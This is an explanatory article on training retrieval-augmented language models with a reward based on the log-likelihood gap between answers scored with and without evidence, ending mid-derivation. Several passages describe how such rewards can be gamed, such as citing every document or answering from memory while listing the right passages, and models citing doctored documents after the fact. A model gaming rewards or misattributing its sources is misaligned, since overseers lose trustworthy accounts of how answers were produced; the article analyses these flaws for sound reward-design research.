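# The log-likelihood gap with and without evidence as a training signal for grounded answers

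## Answering from noisy documents, and the rewards used to train for it

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and computes a probability for each piece. Combining these probabilities gives a log-likelihood, a score for how likely the model is to give a particular answer. The likelihood gap is an answer's log-likelihood with the evidence in the prompt, minus the same answer's log-likelihood after the evidence is removed, replaced or hidden. Since 2025 several research groups have used this gap as a reward in training, hoping for models that answer from the documents they are given and rely less on memory.

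### Retrieval and noise

The log-likelihood gap is used mainly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents for a question, software pastes them into the prompt, and the model writes an answer. Suppose the question is "Which city is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?" and the search returns twenty documents. Document 3, an article about the building, names Jørn Utzon as the architect. Document 11, a short biography of Utzon, gives his birthplace as Copenhagen. The model has to combine the two to answer, and researchers call such questions multi-hop. These two are the supporting documents, and the other eighteen are noisy documents, including a history of the Harbour Bridge, a page on Copenhagen's own opera house, and a biography of Ove Arup, the engineer whose firm worked on Utzon's building and who was born in Newcastle upon Tyne.

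These proportions are realistic. Two standard multi-hop datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, supply 10 and 20 paragraphs per question. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled questions from both for *Effective and Transparent RAG*, and the sampled questions take two to three reasoning steps on average. Among noisy documents, *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) distinguishes distracting ones, which are close in meaning to the question but do not support the answer, from random ones. The page about Arup is distracting, while a page about Peruvian railways would be random.

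Distracting documents lower accuracy even when the right document is also in the prompt. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters the correct passage plus one irrelevant passage. When the irrelevant passage was a strong distractor, accuracy fell by about 6 to 11 points, and the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, dropped from 81.1% to 75.2%. One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The prompt included the passage with the answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, but a second passage mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to call it a popular misconception, and Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Better search does not solve this problem, since adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results, made the irrelevant passages near the top of the list more distracting.

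Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a much larger effect. On MuSiQue, Gemini-2.5-Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored 87.3 without added noise, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a "hard negative". The last score comes from a stress test, since a language model wrote the hard negatives to fit each question, and ordinary search results rarely fit so closely. Contradiction also lowers accuracy. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that creating a conflict by altering one document in a sufficient set cut a model's accuracy on the medical questions of MedQA from 35% to 23%.

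Random documents matter less than distracting ones. A 2024 paper, *The Power of Noise*, reported that random documents help. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced that result but traced most of it to an awkward prompt and a limit of 15 output tokens, which cut answers short. With a better prompt and a higher output limit, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.1% with the right document alone and 86.8% with fourteen random ones added. Distracting documents still lowered scores in the reproduction, at least with the older models and original prompt. A single one reduced Llama 2's score from 56% to between 43% and 46%, depending on the right document's position.

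### Correct, supported, used

A RAG system's answer should be correct, the documents should support it, and the model should have used them to produce it. Any of these can hold without the others, as the Opera House question shows.

| What happens | Answer | Correct | Supported | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses Utzon's biography, and the model answers from its weights | Copenhagen | yes | no | no |
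| The biography wrongly gives Aalborg, where Utzon grew up; the model makes the same mistake from its weights | Aalborg | no | yes | no |
| The model takes the birthplace from the page about Arup | Newcastle upon Tyne | no | no | yes |
| Both supporting documents are there, but the model answers from its weights | Copenhagen | yes | yes | no |
| The model joins the two supporting documents | Copenhagen | yes | yes | yes |

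A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights, without documents. An answer is grounded when the model bases it on the supplied documents and they support it. A grounded answer can still be wrong, as it would be if a model copied "Aalborg" from the faulty biography.

The last two rows have the same text, so reading the answer can't tell them apart. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, draw this distinction for citations. They define a citation as faithful only if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affects it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory, then attach a document that happens to agree. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the document didn't affect the answer.

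To test for this, Wallat and colleagues took an answer from Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, copied a few words of it into a different document and ran the model again. When the model repeated the same statement, it cited the doctored document up to 57% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and subtracted the rate at which the model cites that document without the planted words. This left 9% to 15% on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on one of web text. They concede that citing the doctored document could count as following instructions, since it now contains the words. Still, if pasting in four words can change a citation, the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

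### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each output. The model in training, called the policy, writes complete outputs, called rollouts. A program gives each rollout a reward, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. The difficulty is to decide what counts as high, since a reward that is good on a hard question may be poor on an easy one. Older methods train a second model to estimate the reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that second model: it samples several rollouts for the same question and compares them with each other. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

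$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of the rollout likelier, a negative one makes them less likely, and every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose that two of eight rollouts answer "Copenhagen" and earn 1, while six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The standard version also limits the size of each update and includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of the model.

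If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy that answers correctly with probability $p$ produces such a group with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 43% for $p = 0.9$ and $G = 8$. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran an untrained Qwen3-1.7B eight times on each of 37,970 maths problems and got all-right or all-wrong groups on 51.4% of them.

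Suppose eight rollouts all answer "Copenhagen", four from the documents and four from memory. A reward for correctness scores them equally, so the update contains no push towards the documents. A graded reward that scored the two groups differently would provide that push, but dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between rewards. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that rewards of 0.49 and 0.51 become advantages of −1 and +1. The paper sets a minimum value for the denominator to limit this effect.

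### Rewards for answers and for citations

The most common reward for RAG is an outcome reward, which scores the correctness of the final answer by comparing it with a reference answer, the correct answer stored in the dataset. Ren and colleagues give 1 point if the two strings are identical, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. Zhao and colleagues use word overlap, which allows partial credit. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a likelihood-gap reward for RAG, describes a looser check of whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response.

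Outcome rewards raise accuracy. *Search-R1* (2025), which used a simple reward of this type to train models to issue their own search queries, reports average relative improvements of 41% and 20% over RAG baselines for two models. String matching makes mistakes, though. "He studied in Copenhagen but came from Aarhus" passes the looser check, and a correct answer in unexpected words fails the strict one. The more serious problem for grounding is that a correct answer from memory gets full credit. When Tan and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, it answered 29% of their benchmark questions correctly without documents, against 72% with them.

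An outcome reward doesn't reliably teach a model to cope with noise either. Lee and colleagues used one to train Qwen3-4B on data that included distractors, and the model's average score over eleven varied datasets improved. But when the prompt contained a random document, training lowered accuracy on all three RAG datasets (from 60.4 to 58.6 on MuSiQue, and by more on the other two). With hard negatives, training raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 17.5 to 22.4 but lowered it by about a point on the other two. The training data came from a general-purpose collection, so a set built around multi-hop questions might do better.

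Citation rewards aim more directly at the documents. They need labels for the supporting documents, which HotpotQA and MuSiQue provide. In the version that Tan and colleagues write down, the reward is the share of supporting documents whose markers appear in the response:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = \frac{\text{number of supporting documents with a marker in the response}}{\text{number of supporting documents}}$$

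For the Opera House question, a response must cite both "[doc 3]" and "[doc 11]" to score 1. A response that cites all twenty documents also scores 1, because the formula has no penalty for extra markers. The score can be too low as well, since a model that used both documents but wrote the markers wrongly gets 0.

Ren and colleagues use a stricter design. The model must list the useful passages before it answers, and it earns 1 point for exactly the right list, half a point for partial overlap and nothing for a miss. If the format, the list and the answer are all right, it earns a bonus of 10. This reward encourages the model to find the supporting passages, but the list score depends only on the passage numbers it writes. A model that has memorized Utzon's birthplace can pick out documents 3 and 11 by matching names, answer from memory and still earn the bonus.

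Khan and Bhuyan found that training search agents with answer rewards did not detectably improve their citations on any of four datasets. They applied their planting test to three agents, all trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared them with that starting model. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the starting model followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases and the agents in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%. One agent got slightly worse on the web text. The test could detect a change of about 7 points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. The agents were also given fixed passages, although they had learned to search for themselves. None of the three was trained with a citation reward, so the result doesn't show how well one would work.

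A separate check for support can use an entailment model, which is a classifier that judges whether a passage implies a statement. But this model would pass both of the last two rows in the table above, and telling them apart requires looking at something other than the text of the answer.

### Scoring a fixed text

The model's own probabilities are one place to look. A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because these products quickly become tiny, researchers add logarithms instead. For a text $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $x$, the log-likelihood is

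$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Log-likelihoods computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. Suppose "Copenhagen" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. The probability of the word is 0.45, and its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.11 = −0.80 nats. Values closer to zero mean more probable text, and a rise of 0.69 nats means the probability has doubled. Every extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so long answers usually score below short ones, whatever their quality.

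To compute this number, one feeds the model the prompt followed by the fixed text and records the probability it gave, at each position, to the token that actually comes next. This procedure, called teacher forcing, takes a single pass through the model and requires no new text from it. It works with any prompt, including one after which the model would almost never have produced that text.

A trainer can take a rollout with the answer "Copenhagen", score it with all twenty documents in the prompt, then delete the two supporting documents (3 and 11) and score the same words again. The answer's probability should drop if the model got it by joining those two documents, and hardly move if it came from the weights. The likelihood gap is meant to measure how much the supporting documents raised the probability of this particular answer, which matching strings and markers does not show.

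## How the likelihood gap is calculated

Write $y$ for an answer, $q$ for the question and $E$ for the evidence. The likelihood gap is then

$$\Delta(y) = \log P(y \mid q, E) - \log P(y \mid q)$$

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of $\Delta$ nats means the evidence made the answer $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely. A gap of zero means the evidence made no difference, and a negative gap means it made the answer less likely. Anything that stays in the prompt for both scores is part of $q$. If a trainer deletes only documents 3 and 11 from the Opera House prompt, $q$ includes the eighteen noisy documents.

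In an invented example, a small model has not memorized Utzon's birthplace. With the two supporting documents in its prompt, it answers "Utzon was born in Copenhagen", counted here as five tokens for simplicity. The answer's log-likelihood is −1.2 with the documents (a probability of 0.30) and −6.4 without them (0.0017). The gap is −1.2 − (−6.4) = 5.2 nats, so the documents made this answer about 181 times more likely. A wordier, 20-token version of the same answer has a gap of 6.0 nats.

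If someone asks the same model which country the Opera House is in, it correctly answers "Australia" from memory. The answer's log-likelihood is −0.5 with the documents and −0.7 without them, a gap of 0.2, so the documents make it about 1.2 times as likely. "Australia" is more probable than the five-token Copenhagen answer with or without the documents, so a reward for likelihood alone would favour it. Its gap is much smaller, though, because subtracting the log-likelihood without the documents removes whatever probability the model would have given the answer anyway.

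### Splitting the gap by token

A log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so the gap is one too. With $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$,

$$\Delta(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \log P(y_t \mid q, E, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The 5.2 nats of the invented answer might divide like this:

| Token | With documents | Without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utzon | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
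| was | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| born | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| in | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Copenhagen | −0.2 | −4.3 | 4.1 |
| Total | −1.2 | −6.4 | 5.2 |

Most of the gap comes from the word the model could not have supplied without the evidence. Some comes from the architect's name, which document 3 gives, and almost none comes from the grammatical words.

Both scores use the same preceding answer tokens, which affects where the gap appears in longer outputs. Suppose the model first writes "Document 11 gives Copenhagen as his birthplace" and then "Answer: Copenhagen". The final word is easy to predict even without the documents because the previous sentence already contains the city, so nearly all of the gap falls on the first mention. Tan and colleagues show a similar pattern in a real response, where document numbers and copied dates have large gaps and repeated citations have much smaller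 ones. The shared preceding tokens explain this decline better than the correction for length that Tan and colleagues attribute it to, because that correction applies to the whole response and can't change how one token compares with another.

### From word counts to model probabilities

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times likelier one event becomes once another has occurred:

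$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

To get the likelihood gap, take the answer and the evidence as the two events and condition every probability on the question:

$$\text{PMI}(y; E \mid q) = \log \frac{P(y, E \mid q)}{P(y \mid q)\,P(E \mid q)} = \log \frac{P(y \mid q, E)}{P(y \mid q)}$$

The last step uses $P(y, E \mid q) = P(E \mid q)\,P(y \mid q, E)$, and $P(E \mid q)$ then cancels. The same identity holds for each token if every probability is also conditioned on the preceding answer tokens. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) use this per-token form in *Trusting Your Evidence* for a method that adjusts the model's probabilities during generation.

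PMI came into the study of language as a way to find words that go together. Psychologists had measured such associations by giving a few thousand people 200 words and asking what came to mind. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, counted words in news text instead. In 15 million words from the Associated Press, "doctors" occurs 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times, and "nurses" follows "doctors" within a five-word window 30 times. With $N$ for the size of the corpus,

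$$\log_2 \frac{30/N}{(1105/N)\,(241/N)} \approx 10.7$$

The logarithms are base 2, so this is 10.7 bits, or 7.4 nats. The window inflates the figure by 2 bits because a word has four chances to appear in it. Subtracting those 2 bits leaves 8.7, which is still a strong association, but lowers the score for "doctor" followed by "with" from 0.96 to −1.04.

Counting fails for rare events because the ratio becomes unstable, so Church and Hanks ignored any pair that occurred five times or fewer. A full answer and a particular set of twenty documents will usually have occurred together once at most. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, describe the same difficulty in education. They wanted to score how much a written summary of a student reveals about a program she wrote later, but they could not use counts because each pair of summary and program occurs only once.

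Research on machine translation got around this by taking the probabilities from a model. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) introduced cross-mutual information, which measures how much a source sentence helps a model predict its translation. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to neighbouring sentences, measuring the average rise in the log-likelihood of the correct translations when the model also receives those sentences. One of its examples is "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb." The German word for church is feminine, so "it" should become "sie", but a system given only the second sentence writes "es".

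An average over a test set can't reward a single output. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) drops the averaging and defines pointwise cross-mutual information (P-CXMI) for one sentence:

$$\text{P-CXMI}(y, x, C) = \log P_\theta(y \mid x, C) - \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $C$ is the context, $y$ is the translation, and $P_\theta$ is the probability under a model with weights $\theta$. The paper also defines a version for single words and notes that the measure would work for any conditional language modelling problem. P-CXMI becomes the likelihood gap when a question replaces the source sentence and documents replace the context.

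A model can score any text, including one that nobody has written before, but the result then depends on the model as well as on the texts. As Fernandes and colleagues note, cross-mutual information equals true mutual information only if the models reproduce the underlying probabilities perfectly. Given the same documents, the answer "Copenhagen" has a small gap for a model that has memorized Utzon's biography and a large one for a model that hasn't. This dependence would be a defect for a linguist measuring how words associate, but it is useful to a trainer who wants to know how much the documents helped this particular model.

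The two probabilities may also be inconsistent with each other. With counts, the overall frequency of $y$ is the average of its frequency after each possible $x$. A language model that gets no documents continues a shorter prompt instead of averaging over the documents it might have received. It may continue with a remark that it lacks the information, and this alone can lower the second score. When Woodrow and Piech asked language models to state such probabilities in words, the overall frequency was the main source of error on two of three datasets, which gives some reason to doubt the second score. For example, people who see the word "shove" answer "push" 94% of the time, while "push" makes up only 0.05% of answers to all cue words, which gives a PMI of 7.54 nats. A model may estimate fairly well how common "push" is in English but not how common it is as an answer across all cue words.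 The finding carries over only loosely to probabilities read off token by token, because these models stated theirs in words.

Fernandes and colleagues took both scores from one model, which they had trained to translate with varying amounts of context, including none. If the scores had come from two models, part of the difference could have come from the models' architecture, training or random seed.

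### Which text to score

Rewards built on this formula have different names. Tan and colleagues call theirs "evidential contribution". *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "information gain", though a footnote adds that the quantity is strictly a log-likelihood ratio. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "evidence-access log-likelihood ratio". Every version requires four choices, and the choice of text most affects what a model can learn from the reward.

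One option is to score the model's own output. Tan and colleagues score the whole response. Guo and colleagues train a model that runs its own searches, and they score only the next piece of reasoning and the next query it writes after reading a set of results. When they tried scoring everything that followed, the score also reflected later searches and reasoning.

The other option is to score the reference answer. Liang and colleagues, who also train a model that searches, do this with teacher forcing after each search, whatever the model later answers. If a question has several accepted answers, they average the scores of up to three.

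Suppose a rollout for the Opera House question ends in "Aarhus". Scoring the output measures how much the documents raised the probability of "Aarhus", and scoring the reference measures how much they raised the probability of "Copenhagen". Scoring the reference can therefore distinguish good searches from bad ones even when all the rollouts are wrong, which an outcome reward can't do. But it requires a stored answer, and it doesn't directly show whether the rollout's own answer came from the documents. Scoring the output does, but it can reward a wrong answer copied from a document as much as a right one.

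### What to put in the comparison context

The simplest comparison context is the same prompt with the evidence deleted. Tan and colleagues delete the supporting documents one at a time and leave the noisy documents in place, so they need labels that identify the supporting ones. Deletion shortens the prompt and moves everything after the cut to an earlier position. Either change could affect the probabilities independently of the deleted content.

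Liang and colleagues replace the evidence for this reason. They take documents that searches for other questions in the same training batch returned, so the prompt keeps roughly its normal length and structure but loses the relevant content. A single replacement might be unusually misleading, so they use three and average the log-likelihoods:

$$\Delta(y) = \log P(y \mid q, E) - \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \log P(y \mid q, E'_j)$$

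where $E'_1$, $E'_2$ and $E'_3$ are the replacements. Their model also writes a short summary after each search, and they swap this too, since it may state the answer.

Liang and colleagues report scores from their training runs, in nats per token. One question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The reference answer, Maximilian Wundt, scored −1.82 with the retrieved documents and −3.54 with random ones, a gap of 1.72. For the capital of France, "Paris" scored −0.15 and −0.28, a gap of 0.13, because the model hardly needed the documents. For the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, "1889" scored −0.42 with the retrieved documents and −0.18 with random ones, a gap of −0.24, even though the search was good. The researchers explain that the documents also mention 1887, when construction began, which took some probability away from the right year.

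Guo and colleagues keep the evidence in the prompt but hide it with an attention mask. A language model draws information from earlier tokens through attention weights. For every token of the scored step, the mask sets the weights on the latest search results to zero in all layers. The prompt keeps the same tokens in the same positions, so neither length nor order can explain the difference in likelihood. However, the model probably never saw this input pattern in training.

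In Guo and colleagues' design, the search results come directly before the scored step. In many RAG prompts, however, the question comes between the documents and the answer, so the model's internal state at the question's tokens carries information from the documents. If a mask blocked only the answer's attention to the documents, that information could still reach the answer through the question's tokens.

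### Which model does the scoring

The scoring model can be the current policy or a frozen copy. All three designs take the scores from the policy itself. Guo and colleagues call their scorer the "frozen rollout policy", but it stays frozen for only one update. The version of the policy that generated a batch of rollouts also scores it, and the next batch gets a newer version. They also treat the reward as a fixed number during the update, as is usual in reinforcement learning, so the update does not directly adjust the weights to change an existing rollout's score.

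The scorer changes along with the policy, so the same answer with the same documents can have a gap of 5.2 early in training and a different one later. Scoring with a copy of the model frozen at the start of the run would remove this drift, but the gap would then measure what the documents add for the initial model rather than the current one. The frozen copy would also take up memory, unless the trainer already kept one for the KL penalty.

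### How to handle length

The plain sum grows with every token whose gap is positive. The 15 extra tokens in the wordier Copenhagen answer add only 0.8 nats between them, but that is enough to put it ahead. Liang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues divide by the number of tokens $T$, and Tan and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{T}$. For the invented answers this gives:

| Treatment of length | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
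|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Sum divided by $\sqrt{T}$ | 2.33 | 1.34 |
| Sum divided by $T$ | 1.04 | 0.30 |

The short answer earns the higher reward under either division. To match it, an answer four times as long needs four times the total gap when the divisor is $T$ (20.8 nats here), but only twice the gap when it is $\sqrt{T}$ (10.4 nats). Tan and colleagues chose $\sqrt{T}$, the milder correction, so that long responses with real content could still earn a substantial reward.

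Whether to average over length has less influence on behaviour when the scored text is a reference answer, because the policy can't change that text's length. Liang and colleagues average so that they can apply the same thresholds to short and long answers. When the policy writes the scored text, it controls the length, so the choice affects what it learns.

The table sets the three designs beside the measure from translation research.

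| Version | Text | Comparison context | Scoring model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-CXMI | a given translation | context deleted | one trained translation model | sum |
| Tan and colleagues | the model's whole response | supporting documents deleted one at a time | policy | divided by $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Liang and colleagues | reference answer | three random replacements | policy that wrote the rollouts | divided by $T$ |
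| Guo and colleagues | the model's next step after a search | latest results hidden by a mask | policy that wrote the rollouts | divided by $T$ |

### The extra cost

Scoring a fixed text takes much less compute than generating it, because scoring takes a single forward pass (one run of the model) and generation takes one for every new token. The gap requires one score with the evidence and at least one without it. A GRPO trainer normally computes the probabilities of its rollouts already, so when the scored text is the model's own output, the gap can require as little as one extra pass.

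In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the extra pass raised the time per training step from 223.6 to 244.1 seconds (9.17%) for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 417.2 to 436.5 seconds (4.63%) for one with 7 billion. It added about 20 seconds in both cases, but the percentage is lower for the larger model because the rest of the step takes longer.

Liang and colleagues score four contexts per search, one real and three random. They sample five rollouts per question, and the number of searches settles at about 1.85 per rollout, so they score roughly 37 contexts per question. This lengthens a step by only 6.4%, from 236 to 251 seconds, because the four contexts run as one batch, share the computation for the part of the prompt they have in common, and require scoring only a few tokens of text. Writing the rollouts takes 182 seconds of the same step.

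The method of Tan and colleagues needs one comparison pass per supporting document for each rollout. A question with two supporting documents and a group of eight rollouts therefore needs 16 passes, each over a long prompt and a full response. The computation up to the first deleted document can in principle be reused, but if that is document 3 of 20, the model has to process nearly the whole prompt again. Tan and colleagues give no timings, though they list slower training among their method's limitations. In all three designs, the extra computation happens only during training, because the finished model answers questions without computing the gap.

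## What the formula implies before any experiment

Some properties of the likelihood gap follow from its definition, so they hold for any model and any training data. These properties determine which answers can receive a high reward and which faults don't reduce it.

### Influence without support

Suppose a model answers the same question many times with the evidence in its prompt. The average gap of its answers is

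$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid q, E)}[\Delta(y)] = \sum_y P(y \mid q, E) \log \frac{P(y \mid q, E)}{P(y \mid q)}$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the evidence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if the evidence changes no probability and positive otherwise. Guo and colleagues state this identity for their reward before dividing it by length. A single answer can still have a negative gap, and the average gap over answers sampled without the evidence is zero or negative.

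So the gap measures how much the evidence influenced the output, which is not the same as how well the evidence supports it. In an invented case, the Opera House prompt contains all twenty documents, the comparison context contains none, and the model answers with a place name:

| Answer | Probability with documents | Without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| Newcastle | 0.10 | 0.002 | 3.91 |
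| anything else | 0.10 | 0.978 | −2.28 |

The average gap, weighted by the probabilities with documents, is 3.11 nats. But the largest gap is for Newcastle, where Arup was born. No document supports Newcastle as an answer to this question, but one mentions it, and that alone made it fifty times as likely.

Tan and colleagues would avoid this error because they leave the noisy documents in both prompts, so the page about Arup raises both scores. But the same error can occur within a supporting document. If Utzon's biography also mentions that he grew up in Aalborg, deleting the biography may lower the probability of "Aalborg" as well as "Copenhagen".

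A word can become a much more probable answer just by appearing in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked five models questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, preceded by a sentence about white bananas, a sentence about Ottawa, or a single random word such as "Promotion". In each case, the word from the prompt became more probable as an answer. Such words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the rise could be 10-fold to 100-fold, a gap of 2.3 to 4.6 nats. False sentences ("bananas are green") had a stronger effect than true ones.

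*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the test to whole sentences, using a score identical to the likelihood gap divided by the number of tokens. In one example, the prompt states that Paris is part of France and then asks which country Tokyo is in, and the score is computed on the sentence about Paris. Across six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, sentences copied from the prompt gained 2.02 per token on average, although none of them was the correct answer. In the example from Liang and colleagues, real documents added 1.72 nats per token to "Maximilian Wundt". The comparison is rough because the models and baselines differ, but copying alone can evidently produce a gap as large as useful evidence does.

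Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use the KL divergence itself and call it the "persuasion score" of a context. With open-ended questions, they found that contexts mentioning the subject of the question were more persuasive than contexts that didn't, for at least 95% of the topics. They counted a context as relevant if it mentioned the subject, even if its statement was false, as in one example that gives the capital of Slovenia as Oz.

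Some related rewards use a drop in uncertainty instead. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain from a search as the reduction in entropy over the model's possible answers. If documents move a model from 90% "Aarhus" and 10% "Copenhagen" to the reverse, the entropy doesn't change, while the KL divergence is 1.76 nats. A misleading document that makes the model sure of a wrong answer does reduce the entropy, and would earn a reward. Hu and colleagues point this out, and for training they switch to the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer, which is a likelihood gap. The two measures agree on average over everything a search might return, as *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching*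 (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains, but for a single result they can differ even in sign.

### A ceiling on what the model already knows

No probability exceeds 1, so the log-likelihood with the evidence is at most zero. It follows that

$$\Delta(y) \le -\log P(y \mid q)$$

An answer that is already probable without the documents therefore has a small gap, however well the documents support it. For the three training examples from Liang and colleagues, in nats per token, the ceilings are:

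| Reference answer | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 1889 | 0.18 | −0.24 |
| Maximilian Wundt | 3.54 | 1.72 |

The best possible page about the Eiffel Tower could have produced a gap of 0.18. The actual page was correct but produced a gap of −0.24. The gap has an upper limit but no lower limit, so for a well-known answer a good document can gain little and lose a fair amount. Liang and colleagues treat any gap between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero, so no document could earn a reward for "Paris" or "1889".

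Du and colleagues average the persuasion score over many contexts to get a question's "susceptibility", which can't exceed the entropy of the model's answers without context. In the model they examined most closely, susceptibility was lower for questions about people and places that appeared often in the training data.

The ceiling limits how well the gap can measure grounding. Suppose a model has memorized Utzon's birthplace. In one rollout it answers "Copenhagen" from its weights, and in another it works through documents 3 and 11 and gives the same one-word answer. Both rollouts have the same small gap when scored on that word. The formula compares how likely the model is to write the answer with and without the documents, and this comparison is evidence about how the model produced the answer only when it could not have answered without them.

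An answer can have a large gap and still be improbable. "Maximilian Wundt" has by far the largest gap of the three, but with the documents it still scored −1.82 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 16%, compared with 66% for "1889". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing how evidence confirms hypotheses, illustrates the difference between a raised probability and a high one with a medical test, where a positive result makes a rare disease more likely but may still leave it unlikely.

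### Unsupported text costs nothing

If an answer consists of a part $a$ followed by a part $b$, its gap is

$$\Delta(a, b) = \Delta(a) + \left[\log P(b \mid q, E, a) - \log P(b \mid q, a)\right]$$

When $b$ is equally likely with and without the documents, the bracket is zero. For example, if the documents have no bearing on weddings, adding "The building is popular for weddings" to the five-token Copenhagen answer leaves the gap at 5.2, whether the sentence is true or false. A reward for likelihood alone would fall by several nats, but the subtraction cancels that fall.

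A correction for length does penalize the addition. When the score is divided by $\sqrt{T}$, five extra tokens of this sort lower it from 2.33 to 1.64. But five tokens that repeat a documented fact would receive the same penalty, because it depends on length.

In practice, evidence may even raise the log-likelihood of a sentence it doesn't support. Liu and Chu put a statement of opinion in the prompt, asked an unrelated survey question, and scored a statement of the opposite opinion. In the largest models, the opposite statement's log-likelihood rose by roughly 0.8 to 1.0 per token. They attribute the rise to shared topic and style, and a sentence can share both with a document while contradicting it.

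In Bayesian confirmation theory, a part of the philosophy of science, evidence $e$ confirms a hypothesis $h$ if it raises the probability of $h$ given background knowledge $k$. One proposed measure of the strength of confirmation is $\log[P(h \mid e, k)/P(h \mid k)]$. This is the likelihood gap when $h$ is the answer, $e$ is the documents and $k$ is the question.

The problem of irrelevant conjunction comes from adding an unrelated claim to a well-confirmed one. Pitts (2011), in *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism*, uses the hypothesis that all swans are white and all lions are brave, with some white swans as the evidence. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, describe a fictional Dr. Cheap, who adds hypotheses from another field to a colleague's hard-won result and claims that the data support the combination as well as they support the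 result alone.

By the ratio measure, Dr. Cheap is right. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, call a claim $X$ irrelevant if, once $H$ is given, adding $X$ makes the evidence $E$ neither more nor less expected. Leaving out the background knowledge, Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(H \wedge X \mid E)}{P(H \wedge X)} = \frac{P(E \mid H \wedge X)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)}$$

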